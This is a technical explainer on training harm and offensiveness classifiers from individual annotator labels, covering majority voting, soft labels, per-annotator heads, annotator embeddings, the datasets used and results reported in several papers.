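# Multi-annotator and soft-label training for harm and offensiveness classifiers

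## What does a harm classifier learn from, and what does a majority vote discard?

A harm classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text is hateful, offensive, toxic or otherwise harmful. Websites use these programs to filter comments, warn users before they post and select cases for human moderators. For example, the *New York Times* and other news sites used the Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, to moderate comments (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*).

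Most harm classifiers learn from comments labelled by people, called annotators. Several annotators usually label each comment, and they often disagree. The standard practice is to keep the majority label and discard the rest. Multi-annotator and soft-label training are attempts to use the discarded labels. A multi-annotator model learns from each person's own labels, through either a separate output or a learned vector for each annotator. Soft-label training uses the share of annotators who chose each label.

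### How a harm classifier is made

Harmful comments are rare in a random sample, so dataset builders search for them. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) searched Twitter and the social network Gab with lists of words common in abusive posts. Kumar and colleagues scored comments with the Perspective API and oversampled the score range where annotators in a pilot had agreed least. Choices like these change how much annotators disagree in the finished dataset. If they split on a third of its comments, that rate may not hold for the platform the comments came from.

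Annotators then read each comment, usually with written guidelines, and label it as harmful or not, or rate it on a fixed scale.

The model has two parts. An encoder, which is a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, turns each comment into a vector (a list of numbers). Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, used the encoder BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 entries. An output layer then multiplies the vector by a table of weights and produces one score per possible label. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With a score s₀ for "not harmful" and s₁ for "harmful",

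p(harmful) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁)).

Scores of 0 and 2, for instance, give a probability of 0.88. Training measures the error with cross-entropy, which for a single label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. If the label is "harmful", the error is 0.13 when the model gave that label a probability of 0.88 and 2.1 when it gave 0.12, so confident mistakes produce large errors. Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and the output layer in many small steps to reduce the average error.

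Nothing in this procedure requires one label per comment. The majority vote happens earlier, when somebody reduces a table of answers to a list.

### The annotation matrix

Davani and colleagues write that table as a matrix with one row per comment and one column per annotator. The entry y_ij is annotator j's label for comment i, and it is empty if annotator j never saw the comment. The invented matrix below has four comments and five annotators, A to E, where 1 means "harmful" and 0 means "not harmful". The last two columns hold the majority label, also called the hard label, and the soft label, here the share of annotators who answered "harmful".

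| Comment | A | B | C | D | E | Majority label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A slur against a group | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | 1 | 3/3 |
| 2. A joke about the group | 0 | 0 | | 1 | | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3. The same joke, reworded | | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4. A sarcastic reply | 0 | | 1 | | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Comments 2, 3 and 4 are contested, meaning their annotators did not all give the same label. Each has one dissenting label, which differs from the majority label.

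Comments 1 and 3 have the same majority label, so training pushes the model's probability towards 1 on both, although one annotator in three thought the joke in comment 3 was harmless. Comments 2 and 3 are the same joke but have opposite majority labels, because different sets of annotators happened to label them. D, the only annotator who saw both, gave them the same label. Davani and colleagues point out that majority voting can create contradictions that no individual annotator's labels contain, and that the model has to learn from these as noise.

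Majority voting also underrepresents the views of small minorities. Suppose that one annotator in ten finds a certain kind of joke harmful and the other nine do not. If three annotators drawn at random label each joke, at least one will find it harmful 27% of the time, but at least two, enough for a majority, will do so only 2.8% of the time.

When annotators choose among more than two labels, there may be no majority, and researchers then tend to discard the comment, though such comments are among those people disagreed on most. Mathew and colleagues had three annotators label each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and left 919 of 20,148 posts out of the analysis because all three chose different labels. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026), which studies the severity of cyberbullying on Instagram, excludes 1,757 of 11,310 cyberbullying comments because no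 single severity level was the most common.

Soft labels record how annotators split, but not who voted which way. Comments 3 and 4 have the same soft label, yet E dissented on one and A on the other, so the value 2/3 would not help a model predict E's next label. Soft labels are also coarse. Three annotators can produce only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and if exactly half of a large population found a comment harmful, a panel of three would still be unanimous a quarter of the time. Kumar and colleagues checked for this kind of sampling error in a pilot with ten annotators per comment. After five answers, the share of "toxic" labels was within 10% of the ten-person average on 78% of the comments, so they chose five annotators. This somewhat overstates how well five annotators match the average of a larger group, because their answers make up half of the ten-person average.

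The annotators' individual columns keep information that the other two summaries drop, such as that C called every comment they labelled harmful, while A called only the slur harmful. But the columns alone don't show whether C is stricter than A or received worse comments. A and C can be compared directly only on comments 1 and 4, which both labelled, and they disagreed on one of them. Some cells are also empty. B didn't label comment 4, for example, so a multi-annotator model has to estimate B's answer from B's two labels and everyone else's.

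Real matrices are much emptier than this one, where 12 of 20 cells hold a label. The Gab Hate Corpus, which Davani and colleagues used, has 86,529 labels from 18 annotators on 27,665 posts, so about 17% of its 497,970 cells are filled. Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people label 107,620 comments, with five labels per comment, which fills about 0.03% of the cells.

### Why annotators disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, traces disagreement over labels to the data, the task and the annotators. Whether a dissenting label is worth learning from depends on which of these produced it.

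Some dissenting labels are slips. Xu and Jurgens cite an experiment across four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time. The rate can be far lower. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had nine annotators label Arabic YouTube comments for sexism and included 96 earlier comments again in later batches. On average, the annotators repeated their first answer 93.4% of the time, but they had been hand-picked after three pilot rounds.

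Other disagreement comes from the text. Without its thread, a short comment can read as either a threat or a joke between friends. The task's design also matters, above all the number of labels. Kumar and colleagues used a five-point scale, and all five annotators gave the same rating on only 15% of the comments. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) reduced the same ratings to toxic or not toxic and still found that annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time, so the fine scale explains only part of the disagreement.

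The choice of comments can change the figures just as much. Bisharat and colleagues studied Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators had called cyberbullying, and all five agreed on the severity of only 4.1% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.32 over the whole corpus and 0.09 over these filtered comments on the same four-level scale. Disagreement rates from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

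Annotators can also apply different thresholds, so that one labels more comments harmful overall than another. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's data, the three Moroccan annotators labelled the same 2,325 comments, but one marked 33.2% as sexist and another 55.3%. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since all nine annotators scored at least 95.3% on hidden test comments with clear answers, though those scores don't measure where each annotator sets the threshold for doubtful comments.

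Finally, people hold different views about particular content. Two annotators with the same overall rate may disagree about religious advice on women's dress. These views depend partly on experience. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, having been a target of online abuse multiplied the odds of rating a comment toxic by 1.48, while having witnessed abuse of others multiplied them by 0.78. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, conclude that on more subjective tasks such differences are valid views, not mistakes. That conclusion is harder to defend when annotators were supposed to apply a fixed policy, which raises the question of whose judgement a classifier should act on.

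Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, put part of this into a formula:

individual label = shared baseline + group shift + individual residual.

The baseline is how a broad pool of annotators would judge the comment. The group shift is how far people with the annotator's background tend to differ from that judgement on this comment. The residual is whatever remains, including both mistakes and firmly held personal views. These can't be told apart from an annotator's single label on one comment, so multi-annotator models depend on finding consistent patterns across many comments, which separate them at least in part.

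### The datasets

Three of the datasets that recur in this field were built to study disagreement between people of different backgrounds. DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*) consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In its smaller part, every annotator labelled all 350 conversations, which is rare. D3CODE (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024, *D3CODE*) contains labels from 4,309 people in 21 countries. Half of them received a definition of "extremely offensive" and half used their own. POPQUORN, from Pei and Jurgens, covers four tasks, including judging the offensiveness of Reddit comments. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) gives the number of POPQUORN annotators as 1,484.

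In the table, each "mean" for labels per annotator is the number of labels divided by the number of annotators. MuDAS is Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic dataset, and Insta-CTSR is the Instagram dataset by Bisharat and colleagues.

| Dataset | Judgement | Comments | Annotators | Labels per comment | Labels per annotator | Kept about each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus | hate speech, yes or no | 27,665 | 18 | 3.13 (mean) | 4,807 (mean) | anonymous identifier |
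| HateXplain | hateful, offensive or normal | 20,148 | 253 | 3 | about 240 (mean) | anonymous identifier |
| DICES-350 | safety of a chatbot conversation | 350 | 123 (104 after quality checks) | 123 (104) | 350 | identifier, gender, race, age |
| DICES-990 | safety of a chatbot conversation | 990 | 173 | 60–70 | about 417 (mean) | identifier, gender, race, age, country |
| D3CODE | offensiveness, 5 points | 4,554 | 4,309 | at least 24 | 40, including 5 control questions | identifier, country, gender, age, moral values |
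| POPQUORN | offensiveness, 5 points (one of four tasks) | 45,000 labels over all tasks | 1,484 over all tasks | 8.7 (mean in the test set of Wang and colleagues) | about 30 over all tasks (mean) | identifier, gender, race, age, occupation, education |
| Kumar toxicity data | toxicity, 5 points | 107,620 | 17,280 | 5 | at least 20, about 31 (mean) | identifier, demographics, experience of harassment |
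| Insta-CTSR | cyberbullying severity, 4 levels | 106,618 (9,553 in the main study) | unknown | 5 | unknown | nothing |
| MuDAS | sexism, yes or no | 6,731 | 9 (3 per dialect) | 3 | 2,149–2,325 | identifier, dialect group |

Datasets differ widely in how many annotators label each comment and how many comments each annotator labels. The Gab Hate Corpus has thousands of labels from each of a few people, which suits modelling individual annotators, but barely three labels per comment, which makes its soft labels crude. D3CODE has many labels per comment but few from each annotator. Insta-CTSR does not record who gave which label, so it can support soft labels but not models of individual annotators.

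### What the alternatives promise

The case for multi-annotator and soft-label training rests on three claims. The simplest is that a model trained on individual labels will predict a particular annotator's answer better than an annotator-blind model, which is given only the text and so produces the same output for every annotator.

Calibration is the match between a model's predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so it depends on which frequencies are counted. For comment 3 of the example, a model that matches the distribution of annotators should output a probability of 0.67, while one that matches the majority label should output 1. Soft labels and per-annotator outputs should bring a model closer to 0.67.

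The last promise is that the outputs will do more than repeat the majority label, so a model of E's judgement should differ from it where E does. High average accuracy on individual labels would not show this. In the example, assigning the majority label to every annotator would match 9 of the 12 individual labels. In MuDAS, 34.1% of comments are contested, each with exactly one dissenting label out of three. The same method would match about 89% of individual labels there and miss every dissent.

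## How does a classifier with one output per annotator work?

The most direct way to use individual labels is to give the classifier one output for each annotator. Davani and colleagues built three such models and compared them with a single-output baseline trained on majority labels. The three designs differ in how much of the model the annotators share.

### Three designs

The ensemble trains a separate, complete classifier for each annotator, using only the comments that annotator labelled. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so an ensemble for the 18 annotators of the Gab Hate Corpus has about 2 billion. The ensemble also wastes labels, because annotator B's classifier learns nothing from annotator A's labels, even though much of what the two classifiers have to learn, such as which words are slurs, is the same.

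The multi-label design has one encoder and one output layer, which produces one score per annotator. The sigmoid function turns each score s into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). The layer thus predicts a whole row of the annotation matrix at once.

The multi-task design also has one encoder, but each annotator gets a separate output layer, called a per-annotator head. Each head works like the single output layer of an ordinary classifier. The design is called multi-task because it treats predicting each annotator's judgements as a separate task. A head produces two scores, each of which needs 768 weights and one constant, so it has 1,538 parameters. Eighteen heads add fewer than 28,000 parameters to the encoder's 110 million.

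For yes-or-no labels, the multi-label and multi-task designs can express the same predictions. Softmax over two scores depends only on the difference between them, and the sigmoid of that difference gives the same probability, so any set of heads has an exact equivalent in the multi-label layer, and vice versa. If the two designs score differently on such a task, the cause must be training (the size of the steps, for instance) or chance. With three or more labels, heads are the more natural choice because each head needs only one more score for each additional label.

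A head is small, but it can represent both kinds of systematic disagreement described earlier. If A has a higher threshold than B but they otherwise judge alike, their heads can have the same weights and different constants. If A and B disagree only on jokes about religion, their heads can put different weights on the entries of the vector that reflect religious content. This works only if the encoder keeps information about religious content, because a head has no other access to the text.

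### The loss and one training step

For comment i, the encoder produces a vector hᵢ. The head of annotator j, with weights Wⱼ and constants bⱼ, turns it into probabilities:

pᵢⱼ = softmax(Wⱼhᵢ + bⱼ).

The training error, or loss, for the comment is

Lᵢ = − Σⱼ mᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ(yᵢⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ(yᵢⱼ) is the probability that the head gave to the label annotator j actually chose. The mask mᵢⱼ is 1 if annotator j labelled the comment and 0 if not, so empty cells of the matrix add nothing to the loss. Without a mask, somebody would have to fill the empty cells. In the Gab Hate Corpus, where about 83% of cells are empty, filling them with "not hateful" would bury the real labels under invented ones.

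*Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) reimplements the multi-task design and specifies that the loss is a sum over annotators, as in the formula above. A comment with five labels therefore counts for more than one with three, and annotators who labelled many comments influence the encoder more than those who labelled few.

In the earlier example, A and B labelled comment 2 harmless and D labelled it harmful. Suppose that, before one training step on this comment, the heads give the probabilities in the second row.

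| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label (1 = harmful) | 0 | 0 | none | 1 | none |
| Head's probability of "harmful" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Label minus probability | −0.30 | −0.40 | no signal | +0.40 | no signal |

The total loss is 1.38. The last row gives the direction and relative strength of the correction to each head's "harmful" score. Training lowers the scores that the heads of A and B give this comment and raises the score from D's head. The heads of C and E get no correction from this comment.

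The three corrections then pass back through the heads into the encoder, where they add up. If the heads of A, B and D all had the same weights and constants, they would give the same probability p, and the corrections would sum to 1 − 3p. This is three times the difference between the soft label, 1/3, and p, so the encoder would learn exactly what it would learn from the soft label. Which annotator gave which label affects the encoder only when the heads differ. The encoder can then reduce the loss by changing hᵢ to lower the score from A's head and raise the score from D's.

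The step also changes the predictions for C and E. Their heads stay the same, but the encoder now produces a different vector for the comment and for others like it. One annotator's labels can therefore affect the predictions for another, which can't happen in the ensemble. This sharing can help, because B's two labels are far too few to teach a model what a slur is, but it can also pull the predictions for an unusual annotator towards the other annotators' labels. In practice each step covers a batch of comments, and the corrections from all of them add up in the same way.

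### From many outputs to one decision

To classify a new comment, the model runs the encoder once and applies every head to the resulting vector. Suppose the five heads give probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55 that a comment is harmful. B's head alone predicts how B would judge the comment, in this case as "not harmful".

But a filter usually needs a single answer. Davani and colleagues convert each head's probability into a label and take the majority. In this example, three of the five heads are above 0.5, so the answer is "harmful". Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.41 and the opposite answer. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, average the probabilities from the 106 heads of their HateXplain model, though they credit this rule to Davani and colleagues. The choice matters most when a few heads are very confident and the others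 are close to 0.5.

The model takes a majority vote over all its heads, including those of annotators who would never have labelled the comment. For the Gab Hate Corpus, it outputs the majority of 18 predicted labels, while the majority label in the dataset usually comes from three people. The two majorities can differ even if every head predicts its annotator's labels perfectly. If 7 of the 18 annotators would call a post hateful, the model would output "not hateful", but three annotators drawn at random from the 18 would have a majority for "hateful" 33% of the time. A test against majority labels counts each such case as a model error.

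### Results on the Gab Hate Corpus

Davani and colleagues measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful according to the labels, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags. For example, a precision of 50% and a recall of 70% give an F1 of 58.3. F1 suits this task better than accuracy because hateful posts are rare, so a model that flagged nothing would still be right about most posts.

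| Model | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not reported |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 |
| Per-annotator heads | 59.5 | 63.2 |

Per-annotator heads scored higher than the baseline in both columns. They beat it by 2.2 points on majority labels, even though the baseline trained directly on those labels and the heads did not. One likely reason is that the heads learned from about three labels per post, including any dissenting label, while the baseline learned from only one.

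The ensemble scored 3.8 points below the baseline. Each of its classifiers was trained on only about a sixth of the corpus, on average. Scarce data can't fully explain the gap, because the ensemble did about as well as the multi-label model on individual labels. Part of the reason may be that annotators in this corpus labelled very different numbers of posts. If the individual-label score pools all labels, it mostly reflects the annotators who labelled the most, whose classifiers should be the best. The majority vote, however, gives classifiers with little training data the same weight as the others.

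Separate annotator heads scored 2.6 points higher than the multi-label layer on majority labels and 2.5 points higher on individual labels. Because the two designs can express the same predictions on a yes-or-no task, this difference reflects how they were trained and is little evidence about whether annotators should have separate layers.

Training took 20.5 minutes for the baseline, 22.3 for the heads and 158.4 for the ensemble. Almost all the computation is in the encoder, so adding 18 small heads to it lengthens training by only 9%. The ensemble took nearly eight times as long as the baseline because it processes each post once for every annotator who labelled it. At deployment, it would have to run 18 encoders on every new comment. It also had the lowest score on majority labels and did no better than the heads on individual ones, so this experiment gives no reason to choose it.

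The heads also provide a measure of uncertainty, the variance of their outputs for a post, which is higher when they disagree. Davani and colleagues found that this variance correlated better with disagreement among annotators than traditional measures of uncertainty did. They also trained a separate model to predict disagreement directly, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the observed disagreement. They describe the results for the heads and for the multi-label model as similar, although the heads were not trained to predict disagreement. A correlation of 0.47 is moderate and explains about 22% of the variance, but three labels are such a crude measure of disagreement that even an excellent predictor would fall well short of 1.

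### Results on GoEmotions

Davani and colleagues also tested the designs on GoEmotions, a set of 58,012 Reddit comments that 82 annotators labelled for emotions. They used six of the emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) and treated each as a separate yes-or-no task. None of the six is a harm label, but the annotators disagreed about as much as those of the Gab Hate Corpus. Sarumi and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha values from 0.21 for disgust to 0.35 for fear, compared with 0.25 for hate speech on Gab.

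With all 82 annotators, the classifier with one output per annotator had a higher F1 on majority labels than the baseline for only two of the six emotions. These annotators labeled between 3 and about 4,800 comments each, according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). When Davani and colleagues kept only the annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the classifier had a higher F1 than the baseline for four of the six.

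This fits the idea that a head needs plenty of labels, but it is weak evidence. The ranges of scores for heads and baseline overlapped, and if the two were equally good and the six comparisons were independent, heads would still score higher in at least four of them 34% of the time. Davani and colleagues conclude that across their seven tasks, the six emotions and hate speech, heads perform the same as or better than a model trained on aggregated labels, but the emotion results don't clearly show an improvement. The clearest gain was on the Gab Hate Corpus, where 18 people each labelled thousands of posts.

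### The missing comparison

Davani and colleagues never scored the majority-label baseline on individual labels, which is the comparison most needed to test whether per-annotator models predict individuals better. The heads' F1 of 63.2 on individual labels is higher than the baseline's 57.3 on majority labels, but the two scores are for different targets. F1 depends partly on how common the "hateful" label is, which can differ between the individual and majority labels of the same posts.

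The study could easily have scored a baseline that gives each post one label in the same way as the heads, by using that label as the prediction for every annotator who labelled the post. This baseline might do well, since most individual labels agree with the majority. Without its score, the study shows only that the model with heads did best of three models with one output per annotator, not that heads predict individual annotators better than a majority model would.

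A score from another paper can't fill the gap either. Sarumi and colleagues also tested per-annotator heads on individual labels from the Gab Hate Corpus and got an F1 of 70.5, more than seven points above the original result for the same design on the same corpus. A difference that large between implementations or scoring methods could easily hide the effect in question or be mistaken for it.

Even if the heads beat the majority baseline, they might not have learned how individual annotators differ. They train on all the individual labels, so they could improve just by learning how annotators split. A fair control would be a single output trained on the same individual labels. If it predicted individual annotators as well as the heads did, separate outputs would add nothing to that prediction.

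*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) had already made a similar comparison, with the aim of grading diabetic eye disease more accurately from photographs. Its network had a separate output for each of 30 doctors and one more for all the doctors who had graded fewer than 1,000 images. The baseline trained on the average of the doctors' grades, so it learned from the same opinions but didn't use the doctors' identities. Averaging the 31 outputs reduced the error rate from 23.83% to 21.86%, and learning how much weight to give each output reduced it to 20.58%. *Deep Learning from Crowds* (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2017) used a different design for crowdsourced labels. Its network first estimates one shared answer, and a "crowd layer" then converts it into each annotator's likely label with a small table of weights. Because that table receives only the shared answer, it can represent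 an annotator who often mistakes one category for another, but not one who objects to a particular kind of joke. After training, Rodrigues and Pereira remove the layer and keep the shared answer. Both papers treat disagreement as error around a single truth, and Guan and colleagues scored their model against the consensus of three retina specialists. Their results show that annotators' identities can help a model approach a correct answer, which is a different task from predicting each annotator's label.

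Belay and colleagues more recently tried a compromise between a single output and one per annotator, giving one output to each cluster of annotators who label similarly. They tested it on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They formed the clusters by measuring how often each pair of annotators agreed on the comments both had labelled. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, 11 annotators became three clusters. Davani and colleagues had suggested such grouping because it gives each output more labels to learn from. Belay and colleagues reported better results than with either majority voting or individual annotators, but they too scored their models against majority labels. They also took a majority vote within each cluster before training, so a dissenting label could still be lost.

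## How do annotator embeddings work?

The model learns one vector, or embedding, for each annotator and combines it with the text, so a single output layer can give different answers for different annotators. The embedding adjusts a judgement that all annotators share. A per-annotator head, by contrast, has to learn almost everything about its annotator's judgement from that one person's labels.

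### Offset and interaction

In its simplest form, the score for annotator j on comment i has three terms:

sᵢⱼ = tᵢ + bⱼ + uⱼ · vᵢ.

The model adds a text term, an annotator offset and an interaction term, and the sigmoid turns the sum into the probability that the annotator labels the comment "harmful". The text term tᵢ depends only on the comment, while the offset bⱼ depends only on the annotator and is higher for people who call more comments harmful. The interaction term multiplies each entry of the annotator's vector uⱼ by the matching entry of the comment's vector vᵢ and adds up the products. Recommender systems use the same formula with customers in place of annotators and films in place of comments, and jury learning also builds on a recommender model.

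In an invented example, annotator F has an offset of −0.5 and annotator G has an offset of +0.5. Each vector has two entries, the first for religion and the second for politics. A joke about religion has the vector (1, 0), and an insult to a politician has the vector (0, 1). F's vector is (1.5, −0.5) and G's is (−0.5, 0.5).

| | Joke about religion | Insult to a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Text term | 0.2 | −0.4 |
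| F, offset only | −0.3 (43%) | −0.9 (29%) |
| G, offset only | 0.7 (67%) | 0.1 (52%) |
| F, offset and interaction | 1.2 (77%) | −1.4 (20%) |
| G, offset and interaction | 0.2 (55%) | 0.6 (65%) |

With the offset alone, G's score is 1.0 above F's on every comment. All annotators then rank comments in the same order and differ only in their thresholds. The interaction lets F score higher than G on the joke and lower on the insult, which offsets alone cannot do.

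In a trained model, only the relations between vectors, such as their distances, can be interpreted. Rotating all annotator and comment vectors in the same way leaves every prediction unchanged, so a single entry in a vector has no fixed meaning such as "religion".

### How embeddings differ from heads

A head for a yes-or-no task contains the same three terms. The average of all the heads' weights gives the text term, each head's deviation from that average corresponds to uⱼ, and the head's constant is the offset. An embedding needs fewer parameters than a head when the annotator's vector is short. If the vector has ten entries, a shared table of 7,680 weights reduces the encoder's 768 numbers to ten, and each annotator then needs only ten numbers and an offset. For the 17,280 annotators in the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, this comes to about 0.2 million parameters, compared with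 26.6 million for separate heads. Those annotators gave about 31 labels each, so a head would have about 50 parameters per label.

Short vectors can represent only a few shared ways in which annotators differ, so they may not fit an annotator with an objection that hardly anyone else has.

In practice, many embeddings are as long as the encoder's own vectors. An embedding with 768 entries is half the size of a yes-or-no head, but its starting point is a greater advantage than its size. An embedding close to zero barely changes the model's shared judgement, so an annotator with three labels gets roughly the predictions of an average annotator, whereas a separate head trained on those three labels would still be close to its random starting weights.

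### Adding the annotator before the encoder

*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds the annotator's vector to the input of the special token that BERT places at the start of each text. The classifier uses the encoder's output at that token, and every layer of the encoder can combine the vector with the words. This allows much richer interactions between the annotator's vector and the text than a single product does, but the encoder has to run again for every annotator.

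Before adding the vector, the model multiplies it by a weight that depends on the text:

α = (WₛEₛ) · (WₐEₐ).

Here Eₐ is the annotator's vector, Eₛ is the average of the comment's input vectors, and Wₛ and Wₐ are learned 768 by 768 matrices. An annotator's vector can therefore matter a lot for one comment and hardly at all for another. Because averaging discards word order, the weight given to the annotator's vector can depend on which words a comment contains but not on who is insulting whom.

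Deng and colleagues also test a second vector, the annotation embedding. The model learns a vector for each possible label, and an annotator's annotation embedding is the average of the vectors for the labels they gave to other training comments. If an annotator labeled 30% of those comments harmful and the rest harmless, their embedding is 0.3 times the "harmful" vector plus 0.7 times the "harmless" one. The embedding reflects how often the annotator used each label, but not which comments they applied it to.

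The paper says the added parameters make up less than 1% of the model, but its formula gives about 2.9 million for the dataset with the most annotators, which is 2.6% of BERT-base. Giving each of that dataset's 1,481 annotators a separate five-label head would take 5.7 million parameters.

The experiments cover eight datasets, plus the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues. The baseline is a model trained on the same individual labels without annotator identities, a control that the study by Davani and colleagues lacked. The table gives each BERT-base model's accuracy, in percent, on individual labels from annotators who also appear in the training data. The "usual label" column gives the accuracy of always guessing the annotator's most frequent label, regardless of the text.

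| Dataset | Possible labels | Usual label | Text only | With annotation embedding | With annotator embedding | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement (offensive tweets) | 2 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| HS-Brexit (hateful tweets) | 2 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 87.7 |
| Pejorative (pejorative words in tweets) | 3 | 51.9 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| Kumar toxicity data | 5 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.1 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
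| Sentiment | 5 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| GoEmotions | 4 | 41.3 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Humor (which of two texts is funnier) | 3 | 45.7 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 58.2 | 53.9 |
| CommitmentBank (whether a text implies a claim) | 7 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 44.4 |
| Friends QIA (meaning of indirect answers) | 5 | 45.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 61.5 | 62.0 |

Annotator embeddings help most on sentiment, where they gain 17.5 points over a model given only the text. On toxicity, they gain 5.5 points. Annotators rated both on a five-point scale, and in both cases always guessing an annotator's usual answer beats the text-only model. Much of the gain may therefore come from capturing how each person uses the scale. The embeddings' gain on toxicity is 3.2 points when the baseline is the annotator's usual answer.

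The gains are small for yes-or-no offensiveness labels. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison with six encoders on MultiDomain Agreement, a dataset of tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and Covid-19, labelled by 819 annotators. The annotation embedding beat the text-only model with all six encoders, by 0.4 to 1.6 points, but the free annotator embedding did worse than text only with four of them. The annotation embedding, which reflects how often each person chose "offensive", was thus more useful than the free embedding, which could in principle have held much more information about each person.

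On HS-Brexit, where "not hateful" is by far the more common label, adding the annotator embedding barely changed accuracy but raised macro F1 from 57.0 to 66.3. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

The method failed on Friends QIA and Pejorative, which have three annotators each and little disagreement. Only four of about 5,600 items in Friends QIA are contested, so there was almost nothing for an embedding to learn. Under 10% of the tweets in Pejorative are contested, and the embeddings greatly reduced accuracy there with some encoders. With RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, the annotator embedding cut accuracy from 71.9% to 57.7%.

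Accuracy depends heavily on how the model represents the annotator, as tests of two simpler designs show. Writing the annotator's identifier into the text lowered accuracy by 10 points on MultiDomain Agreement and 8 on sentiment. Removing the text-dependent weight from the annotator embedding raised accuracy on MultiDomain Agreement from 75.7% to 76.9% but lowered it on sentiment from 60.2% to 46.1%, below that of the text-only model.

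The sentiment result may show that annotators react differently to different content, but it could also come from how the model was trained. Even an unweighted vector passes through the encoder with the words, so it can interact with them too. Training used very small steps and only three passes over the data, and each sentiment annotator had about 40 labels, so the individual vectors may hardly have changed. The weight tables, which learn from every annotator's labels, could have amplified them.

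### Adding the annotator after the encoder

The annotator embedding can instead be added after the encoder has run. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) does this with AART ("annotator aware representations for texts"), which adds the annotator's vector f(aⱼ) to the comment's vector e(xᵢ) and passes the sum to one shared output layer. The encoder runs once per comment, as it does with separate annotator heads.

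This has a consequence that the paper does not discuss. If the output layer is linear, as its description suggests, then

W(e(xᵢ) + f(aⱼ)) + b = We(xᵢ) + b + Wf(aⱼ).

The last term is the same for every comment, so in AART an annotator's vector shifts the scores by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the comment. On a yes-or-no task, all 768 entries of the vector would affect the prediction only through a single number. A nonlinear layer after the addition would let the annotator's effect vary with the comment.

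AART's loss has three parts. The first is cross-entropy on individual labels, as with heads. The second penalises the length of the annotators' vectors, which pulls them towards zero and keeps the vectors of annotators with few labels from taking extreme values. The third, a contrastive loss, pulls two annotators' vectors together if they gave the same comment the same label and pushes them apart if they gave it different labels.

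Mokhberian and colleagues compared AART with per-annotator heads and with a model trained on majority labels, using MultiDomain Agreement, a corpus of irony, and a set of tweets labelled for offensiveness in a study of racial bias. They scored individual labels in two ways. The pooled score is the macro F1 over all labels, so prolific annotators dominate it. The per-annotator score is the average of each person's macro F1. The figures below are means of ten runs, with AART's contrastive loss switched on.

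| Dataset | Score | Majority-label model | Per-annotator heads | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement | per annotator | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| | pooled | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| Irony | per annotator | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| | pooled | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Racial-bias tweets | per annotator | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| | pooled | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

Models with a separate head for each annotator beat the majority-label model on every pooled score but do worse on every per-annotator score. They do well for annotators who gave many labels and badly for the rest. AART's clearest advantage over these models is 7.8 points in the per-annotator score on MultiDomain Agreement, where annotators gave 60 labels on average but the number varied enormously from person to person. In the irony corpus, where nearly everyone gave about 190 labels, the two methods have similar scores.

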